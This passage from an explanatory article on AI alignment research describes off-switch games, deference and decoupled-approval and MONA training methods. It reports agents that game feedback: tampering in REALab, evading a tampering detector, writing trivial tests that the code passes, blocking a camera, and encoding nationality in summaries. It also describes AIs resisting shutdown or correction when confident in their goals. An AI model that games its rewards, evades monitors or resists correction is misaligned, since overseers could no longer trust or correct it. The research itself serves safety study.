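| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Here the robot stops waiting once its confidence passes 0.9, and one answer can be enough to push it past that. If the robot starts at 0.6 and the person approves, its confidence rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. The next time it faces the same decision, it won't ask, because even if the person pressed the switch, its confidence would fall only to 0.6 and it would still think the action was probably good. In the extreme case, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is certain of an action's value has an incentive to wait only if the person is rational.

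*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this process over many rounds. In each round, a person gives an order, and the robot uses the orders to learn what the person wants and decides whether to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In their simulations, with ten possible actions in each round, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice. When people made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted, but eventually improved more on their orders by disobeying.

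*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this undermines uncertainty as a way to keep a very capable AI under control. Suppose the AI thinks one of three goals is correct, each with probability ⅓, and that people know which. With invented numbers, the AI achieves a value of 1 if it pursues the correct goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, while people left to themselves achieve 0.6.

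| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the goals now | 0.33 |
| Let people switch it off and pursue the correct goal themselves | 0.60 |
| Stay on, observe people until it knows the goal, then pursue it | Nearly 1 |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would let people switch it off. The third option gives it a reason to resist from the beginning, because it can foresee that it will learn more later. Once it has learned all it can, it behaves like an AI with a fixed goal.

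The article considers several repairs, such as making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct goal by watching people. But the AI defers only because it expects people to act on the correct goal, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of what that goal is. If their behaviour suited all the remaining candidate goals equally well, a more capable AI could probably find something that suited all of them better. An AI that could never resolve its uncertainty would pursue the average of the possible goals. It would also resist attempts to change how it learned its goal, just as it would resist attempts to change the goal itself.

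Supporters of assistance games can reply that the robot is right to resist in these examples. If the correct goal is among the candidates and the human model is accurate, a robot that ignores a mistaken press of the switch gives people more of what they want. Milli and colleagues' results support this, since their best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

The reply depends on the model being right, and people often want an off switch in case it is wrong. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of its action, but robots that confident are right only 70% of the time. If a right action is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and not acting 0, then acting is worth 0.4 on average, and waiting for a person who errs a tenth of the time is worth 0.6. But the robot, trusting its 95%, calculates that it should act. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates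 the problem using an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

Milli and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple robot. They assume that what a person wants is a weighted sum of an action's features, and that the robot learns the weights. A heating controller would have the same problem if it modeled its owner's satisfaction as rising or falling steadily with temperature. Whatever weight it learned, it would choose either the hottest or the coldest setting, so an owner who ordered 20 degrees would never get it, however often they repeated the order.

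In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

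They also propose a test for missing features. It relies on a robot that ignores any prior and acts on whichever weights make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model, fitted to that order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model would not have led it to obey almost every time, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The method has been shown to work only in a game where each round is independent of the others, and it wouldn't detect an error that still left every order looking reasonable.

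*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The robot treats the command as evidence about the reward, and if its model is faulty, that evidence can mislead the robot or have no effect. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

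### Making deference part of the objective

If deference disappears when feedback stops being informative, designers can reward deference itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five weighted scores, which measure whether the agent waits for the person, keeps the off switch working, says only true things, avoids irreversible effects and does its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for a failure to wait.

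The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. If its weight is α₁, acting without permission loses 2α₁. The most the agent can gain in return is

$$2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task, and B is the largest possible size of the task reward. With B = 1 and weights of 7 for deference, 4 for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, the agent loses 14 and gains at most 13. It waits whether it is 60% or 99.99% sure that the action is good. Because the calculation doesn't depend on what either side knows, Nayebi also avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

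The drawback is that the agent defers when it shouldn't. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would wait for someone who decided by tossing a coin, and get an expected value of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The driverless car with a toddler on board would let the toddler switch it off. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction and still do harm on average. The design is guaranteed to prevent this only if the person reliably switches the agent off whenever its action has a lower expected value than switching off.

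Nayebi also covers agents that have learned the scores imperfectly. In a single decision, the probability of acting without permission, lying or doing something irreversible is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The extension to longer tasks is much weaker than it looks. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Wγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, while W is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values each step at less than a ninth of the one before, so it hardly plans ahead. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure grows at least ninefold with each additional step and soon exceeds 1.

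Under this design, the agent can also influence the person's decision while it waits. The truthfulness score checks only whether each statement is true, so an assistant can still choose which true statements to make. For language models, Nayebi suggests using an ordinary RLHF score to measure task performance. Among replies that did equally well on the other four scores, the assistant would then choose the one its reward model predicted people would like best.

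## Decoupled approval

An agent that treats feedback as evidence about reward needs a model of the people who give it, and a gap in that model can bring back the incentive to shape their feedback. Decoupled approval doesn't need such a model. The agent still tries to earn good feedback, but its designers set up training so that an action can't improve the feedback on that action.

### Approval-directed agents

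In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this agent *approval-directed*, in contrast to an agent that pursues a goal. An approval-directed chess program plays the move its overseer would think best, even if the program can find a better one.

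The agent is less capable as a result, but it defers more readily. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up, Christiano discusses a system that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it contains about the user's preferences. An evidence agent refrains only if it already gives enough weight to the possibility that people would mind. An approval-directed agent only has to predict that the user would reject the plan, which is easy. It also shuts down if the user would rate that above carrying on, however sure it is that it could be more useful running.

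Depending on its design, such an agent optimizes either feedback or the judgement that feedback is evidence of. In the abstract version, the agent maximizes how good the overseer would judge the action to be on reflection, even if the overseer never expresses that judgement. Any rating the overseer does give is evidence of that judgement, and a rating the agent has tampered with is poor evidence. This agent resembles an evidence agent whose unknown θ is the overseer's opinion of each action. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system of this kind, which consults a person with a very small probability each time it wants to act and otherwise does what it thinks the person would have said.

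But a trained system needs real ratings, and if training rewards high ratings, they become the quantity to maximize. Christiano accepts that this creates an incentive to manipulate people. The incentive applies only when a person looks at a proposed action, not when the system carries one out. But training will still favour proposals that distort people's judgement as they read them.

The size of the ratings matters too. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the ranking is the same, but the detour now has the higher expected rating, 0.999 against 0.99, so the agent takes it. Uesato and colleagues'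 definition requires approval only to rank actions correctly, so it is enough only if the agent knows everything the overseer's ranking depends on.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Uesato and colleagues turned approval direction into a training algorithm for agents that can interfere with their feedback. They used a model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. Each step has four parts:

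1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k.
2. The person's true answer to the query is δ(s, k).
3. The world moves to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the *corruption function*, the rule by which the new state distorts the answer.

For a personal assistant, the state includes the user's mind. The true answer reflects what the user wanted before any manipulation, and the corruption is the difference between that answer and the one the user now gives. The agent learns only from the corrupted answers, but researchers judge it by the true reward.

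The corruption function has much the same role as an evidence agent's human model, since both connect true feedback to observed feedback. But the designer of an evidence agent has to commit to one human model, while Kumar and colleagues look for algorithms that work for a class of corruption functions.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved that no algorithm works for every problem in which the reported reward may be corrupted. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gives a simple illustration. A player has two buttons, one of which earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports what each press earned. After four rounds, the reports start crediting the other button. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and further reports cannot show which.

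A single independent check would settle the question, so Nik Khah gave language models one verified result alongside the reports. Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent will use a check on its feedback well.

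Uesato and colleagues restrict the class to *additive query-independent corruption*:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

Each state adds a fixed amount to the answer, regardless of which action the query was about. For example, pressing a button that raises every score by 10 has this effect.

In ordinary approval training, the agent always asks for feedback on the action it has just taken, so it learns to maximize the action's true approval plus the corruption the action causes. Suppose a tampering action's true approval is 1 point lower than the best action's, but it is 5 percentage points more likely to lead to a corrupted state. Ordinary training will favour tampering if the corruption adds more than 1 / 0.05 = 20 points to the feedback in that state.

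### Asking about a different action

One remedy is to ask first. The agent proposes an action, a person rates it, and only then does the agent carry it out, so the rating arrives before any tampering can happen. This requires a person to keep pace with the agent at every step. Uesato and colleagues get a similar effect without the waiting by having the agent take one action and ask about another. Their policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, repeats these steps:

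1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from the current policy.
3. Take action a and ask the person about k.
4. Receive the answer, δ(s, k) + c_{s′}.
5. Update the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here α is the step size, and the gradient term is the change in the parameters that makes k more likely. A high answer strengthens the action that the agent asked about, not the action it took, even if that action caused the high answer. Setting k equal to a gives ordinary approval training.

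The proof that the corruption cancels takes two lines. Because a and k are independent, the corruption caused by a is independent of the gradient term for k, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

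The last factor is zero because it is the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The average update is therefore the one the agent would have received without corruption. In ordinary training, the same action determines both the corruption and the gradient term, so the average of their product doesn't split into a product of averages, and the corruption stays in the average update.

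Suppose an agent can either work, which has true approval 1, or tamper, which has true approval 0 but adds 10 to whatever answer the person gives. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. In decoupled training, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average answer is 1 + 10p about working and 10p about tampering, so working is ahead by 1 whatever p is.

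Suppose the policy has a single parameter z, and the agent tampers with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so a higher z makes tampering more likely. If the agent now tampers half the time, the gradient term in each update is 0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about working.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Answer | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
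| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, towards working. An agent that could not corrupt its feedback would get the same average. Ordinary training produces only the rows in which the two actions match, and their average is +2.25.

The cancellation holds only on average. A single update can point towards tampering and be 20 times as large as the average update, so the agent needs many answers before the true difference outweighs the noise.

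### Update and convergence incentives

Uesato and colleagues use "incentive" to mean what a learning algorithm pushes a policy towards. An algorithm has aligned *update incentives* if its average update does not lower the expected true approval in any state. It has aligned *convergence incentives* if, with probability 1, the policy converges to one that always takes the action with the highest true approval.

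"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" proves that the decoupled policy gradient has aligned update incentives when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies, as in the example with working and tampering. For a neural network, training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because even policy-gradient training with uncorrupted feedback can settle on an inferior one.

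They also give a decoupled form of Q-learning. It estimates the approval for each action, updates the estimate for the action it gets feedback on, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that the differences between estimates converge to the differences in true approval, but only with a correction that at first seems unnecessary.

The correction is necessary because the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent in the example tampers with probability 0.9 in one half of training and 0.1 in the other. When it tampers often, it also asks about tampering often, so nine tenths of the answers it receives about tampering come from the half with the most corruption. Its answers about tampering therefore average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Nine tenths of the answers about working come from the other half, so the answers about working average 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 =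 2.8. Tampering looks better, even though the agent chose each query independently of the action it took at that step.

The correction gives more weight to an answer when the agent was less likely to ask that question. Both halves then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for working.

Uesato and colleagues ran this two-action example 100 times with each algorithm, from random starting estimates. Decoupled Q-learning with the correction preferred working on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 runs and the ordinary one in none. They also tested policy gradients on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. The decoupled policy gradient came within 20% of its overseer's performance in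 every environment, while ordinary approval training did so in 35%.

### Tampering that favours itself

The proof assumes that tampering raises all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning they raise the answers to queries about themselves in particular. For example, an assistant might send its user an article arguing that assistants should send more such articles.

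Suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average answer is 1 for working and 10p for tampering, so decoupled training favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that tampers 5% of the time gets an average answer of 0.5 for tampering and learns to stop, while one that tampers 20% of the time gets an average of 2 and learns to tamper more. The threshold would be the same if tampering instead took 10 off every answer about working.

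Decoupling still helps here, since ordinary training would favour tampering at any p. But the result now depends on the agent's initial policy. A robot that moves at random may rarely find an effective way to tamper, while a language model trained on a lot of persuasive writing could start above the threshold. A bonus of 100 would lower that threshold to 1%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold if self-aggrandizing actions stay rare enough throughout training, but they don't prove one.

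Other departures from the assumption do less harm. Suppose that ratings stop at five stars, that working deserves four and tampering two, and that tampering adds three stars to every answer. After tampering, both actions get five stars. When the agent hasn't tampered, working still gets two more stars, so the average favours working unless the agent always tampers. The limit on ratings therefore slows learning without reversing it, as would tampering that replaced every answer with the same number.

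Lasting corruption is harmless if it's uniform, because adding 10 to every later answer leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Lasting corruption that favours one action is much worse. Suppose tampering persuades the user to rate tampering 10 points higher for the next 20 answers, and the agent behaves the same whether or not the user has been persuaded. With p = 0.05, the chance that recent tampering is still influencing the user is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Answers about tampering then average 6.4, compared with 1 for working. The threshold for p falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

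Independent sampling offers little protection in this case because the damage comes from something the agent did earlier, not from its present action. The user answers sincerely about an action that nobody has just taken, but the answer is still wrong.

### Apples and movable blocks

To test the algorithms with neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks that it can push or carry. One block moves with each feedback update, so shifting it corrupts only the next reading. The other is a fixed reference point, so shifting it corrupts every later reading.

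In the main task, Unlock Door, an avatar collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues used a program as the overseer. They first trained an agent whose rewards came through a channel it couldn't tamper with, then used that agent's estimates of how good each action was as the approval signal. This overseer judged actions on the task well but was not designed to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

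| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

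The standard agent went for the blocks and ignored the apples. Most of the improvement over this agent came from training each action on approval alone, with no credit for later rewards. An agent trained that way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it would still take one it came across on its way to an apple. Decoupling cut this tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning.

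Each figure is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the reductions look real. Mean returns varied by up to 1, so the 0.3 difference between the two policy-gradient agents could easily be noise.

The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is somewhat biased in favor of the approval methods, because their overseer had already learned the task from rewards that nobody could tamper with. In a real application, people would have to provide that knowledge.

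The remaining 6% is probably accidental, because the agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and disturbed them just as often while collecting apples. An overseer that doesn't penalize such accidents gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism intact, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. Decoupled Q-learning, at 12%, remained above the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network makes the estimates.

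The detector is a useful comparison because penalizing tampering is the obvious alternative. It was a neural network trained on labelled examples from a standard agent that tampered and a secure agent that didn't, and it caught every tampering episode by a standard agent it hadn't seen. The standard agent was then trained with a reward that fell in proportion to the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 0.5. The detector also cut the secure agent's tampering from 6% to 2%.

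The penalty failed once an agent with a strong reason to tamper trained against it. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, whereas earlier agents had carried one block away. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The detector recognized only the kinds of tampering in its examples, so the agent needed to find just one that was missing. The failure appeared late in training, so a developer who checked early would have concluded that the penalty was working.

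The decoupled agents did far better with an overseer that ignored tampering altogether, because they had nothing to gain from evading the overseer. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, using penalties for the tampering that designers can recognize and decoupling for the rest.

A second task, Seek-Avoid, had an overseer trained to disapprove of tampering. Both policy-gradient agents then tampered in 1% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent, so decoupling made no measurable difference. When the overseer did not take tampering into account, its own policy often tampered, and so did agents trained on its approval. Decoupling stops an agent from inflating its feedback, but it can't help if the overseer honestly approves of an action that involves tampering.

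REALab is also easier than the real world in some respects. Agents can collect apples without ever noticing the blocks, and in some experiments the researchers had to place the blocks close to the apples for agents to discover tampering at all. An assistant can't avoid its users like this. The blocks can shift later answers by a constant, but they can't permanently raise the answers about one action, so they can't produce the lasting, selective persuasion that most damages decoupled training. Uesato and colleagues say their additive assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab either. Kumar and colleagues treat failure on the platform as a serious warning and success as only weak reassurance.

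### Overseers who can't foresee the consequences

The theory assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate, including about an action's later effects. Decoupling makes accurate approval harder to give, because the overseer can observe the results of an action the agent took but has to imagine the results of one it didn't take.

The overseer also has to predict the agent's later behaviour. A queen sacrifice in chess may be the best move for a grandmaster but a blunder for a beginner who can't follow it up. The overseer program in REALab rated actions as though the agent would play optimally afterwards, when ideally it would have rated them by how the agent would actually continue. Human overseers might find it awkward to keep adjusting their ratings as the agent improved.

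Christiano's reply to the general worry is that the overseer doesn't need to foresee everything. If an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI knows. That is much easier than finding the diamond. It still requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the AI knows, and Christiano considers it an open question whether AI assistants can keep overseers that well informed.

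Judging actions separately can also miss harm that they cause in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem in language-model agents that ask for permission before acting. An agent might copy customer records into a folder and later share that folder with a supplier. A person could reasonably approve either step, but together they leak the records. The proposed interface tracks where data has been and shows the person a summary of the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. This helps only if the summary is accurate, and the interface's designers acknowledge that the summary brings its own risks.

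People can judge a larger action, such as "book the cheapest direct flight", more easily than a single mouse movement, so larger actions produce better approval. But a larger action can also contain an entire tampering scheme, so an agent that never plans beyond one action can still tamper. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to decouple approval, because limiting an agent to immediate feedback no longer prevents tampering.

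The number of answers required is another practical obstacle. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, with a program answering every query. Earlier approval-based methods learned Atari bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but none of this work combined that efficiency with decoupling.

### Queries that persuade

In REALab, a query is a label for a movement, and reading it can't influence the overseer's judgment. A chatbot's action is a piece of text, and the natural way to ask about it is to show it to the overseer. Reading the text can then corrupt the overseer's feedback, even if the query was chosen independently of what the chatbot did.

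In the earlier plan example, a user gives embellished descriptions a thumbs-up 95% of the time and plain ones 62% of the time. Suppose the assistant sends one description and asks the user to rate another. Any goodwill from the sent description affects all ratings alike, so it cancels out. But the description being rated still gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time if it is embellished and 62% if it is plain, so training favours embellishment as much as before.

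The result might be different if the user rated a neutral account of the action, such as "describe the plan in a way that hides its weaknesses", which most users would reject. But someone would have to write these accounts, and a model that wrote its own would learn which wording people approve of.

Ordinary RLHF with paid raters already has some of the protection that decoupling offers. The rater usually judges a reply that has had no other effect on the world, so there is little outside corruption to cancel, and the main danger is the text itself. Training on real users' ratings is a better candidate for decoupling, because a chatbot's earlier replies can change the mood or opinions of the person who rates the next one. But the proof would not cover a reply that permanently changes what the user thinks of such replies.

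*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can exploit RLHF through the replies it gives people to compare. On certain prompts, the policy produces two distinct types of reply, and the reward model gives the biased type higher scores. The paper proposes testing for separate clusters of replies whose scores differ. This test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering policy and only two for an ordinary model. Decoupling would not stop the tampering, since the bias comes from the replies themselves, not from anything the model does while people compare them.

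### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have applied the decoupled algorithm to a large language model. The closest experiment is in *MONA*, which trains models on immediate feedback. *MONA* describes that experiment's approval signal as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

In that experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform, but a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of nationality. To calculate the approval for each summary, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and then scored the outcome. Since the copy never changed, the model being trained couldn't coordinate with its future decisions.

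The trained model learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone, so the cheating returned. The problem did not appear when a language model judged the summaries instead, without seeing any outcome.

This did not test decoupling, because the approval concerned the summary the model had just written. It does expose a weakness that decoupled training would share if the answers came from real or simulated outcomes. Sampling the query independently removes the influence of the action taken, but the queried action can still influence the process that scores it.

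The mathematics also covers only what training rewards, and a policy can have other goals. OpenAI has found training checkpoints of several frontier models that reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. A model like that might try to influence its overseer even if training updates, on average, did not reward this.

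## Short-horizon training on approval

Training each action on approval alone accounted for most of the drop in tampering in the apple-collecting experiments. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a method around that change in *MONA* (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*). The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because it credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

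The method targets exploits that take more than one step. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action, such as flattery, earns a high reward by itself. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. The DeepMind team consider multi-step hacking harder to catch, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations nobody has seen before.

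### Two objectives

Let s_i be the state at step i, a_i the agent's action, r the reward, T the last step and γ the discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA looks for the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, which replaces the sum of rewards the agent would later collect.

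Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward equal to the fraction of its own tests that the program passes. An overseer scores thorough tests 1 and easy ones 0.8, and this score counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The agent's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.08 |
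| Later reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total, which ordinary training maximizes | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| What MONA maximizes when the agent writes the tests | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours easy tests, MONA favours thorough ones. In the second step, MONA still trains the agent to pass the tests it has written, but the reward for passing them doesn't affect how it learns to write tests.

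### What each agent has a reason to control

The DeepMind team used causal influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives to prove a theorem about this difference. In their diagram, s_i is the state that action a_i directly affects. For an ordinary agent, paths run from the action through s_i and the later states to every later reward. For a MONA agent, the only paths to the objective run from the action through s_i to the immediate reward and the approval.

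| Variable | Ordinary agent | MONA agent |
|---|---|---|
| State directly after the action | Incentive | Incentive |
| Immediate reward | Incentive | Incentive |
| Approval of this action | Not in the diagram | Incentive |
| All later states and rewards | Incentive | No incentive |

Training therefore gives a MONA agent no incentive to win a rater's trust over ten conversations so that the eleventh rating will be higher, but it still rewards making each reply look as good as possible to the rater reading it.

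The theorem doesn't rule out every multi-step exploit. If an overseer happened to prefer short, simple tests, a MONA agent would learn to write easy tests for the approval and then write a trivial program that passes them. The team expects such accidents to be much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits.

### Writing the tests that grade the program

The coding experiment in *MONA* closely resembled the example. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, working on simple Python problems. It wrote ten tests, which a frozen copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers ran each method ten times. The methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether the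 reward for the program was also used to train the test-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. These programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less on its own tests but did better on the separate ones. For the sorting problem, it called Python's sorting function.

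MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, but this didn't become a habit. This is the central result because it didn't depend on the overseer noticing that the tests were easy. Under ordinary training, the exploit earns its full reward if the overseer misses the problem, whereas under MONA easy tests earn no extra reward for making the next step easier.

The agent probably wrote varied tests because it already tended to. The grader would have given full marks to ten copies of one correct test, so MONA gave the agent no positive reason to vary them. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

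### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

If the intended route takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 16, the agent's measured reward is 0.94 for the intended route and 1.84 for the exploit. The intended reward gives +1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the exploit earns −0.16 under the intended reward.

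The DeepMind team calculated approval from the intended reward, by working out how well an agent that did the task properly would fare after each action. They then trained neural networks with PPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues first tried in Minecraft. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the data that DeepMind released give these results:

| | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
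|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent happens to try. To test whether MONA agents avoided the exploit only because they never discovered it, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task.

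They also let training look several steps ahead before relying on approval. Longer horizons helped when random noise was added to the approval, but made the exploit more common. Training could safely look further ahead if the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Outside a toy world, a designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes and would have to guess cautiously.

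The approval in these runs came from an overseer that already knew the right behaviour. Heath replaced that overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

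This result provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's runs, and ran most configurations only once. The best run's average true return was −0.363, and an agent that wanders around for all 50 steps gets −0.5. An agent that has barely learned to push a box won't have learned to block a camera either. The classifiers also had to be trained on examples of the exploit, although MONA is meant to protect people who can't recognize an exploit.

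Heath didn't repeat the full-length training, so the contrast between 91.5% and 0% still rests on DeepMind's own runs.

### Why approval can't come from results

In DeepMind's loan task, a model summarizes an application and then decides from its own summary. DeepMind built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored above this limit, and the MONA agent came close to it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

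The exploit returned when approval was based on the outcomes of decisions made by a frozen copy, because a summary that led to a profitable decision earned high approval even if nobody could see why it worked.

The same change would remove MONA's protection in the test example. If the overseer waited for the program and based approval on how many tests it passed, easy tests would score 1.00 and thorough ones 0.60. This would add an arrow from later states to the approval in the causal diagram, so the agent would again have a reason to control those states.

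An overseer who only forecasts has to see some reason why a step would help, so a step whose benefit is hidden or incomprehensible gets no credit for it. *MONA* sets out a range of ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
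| Predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | Steps whose benefit the overseer can see |
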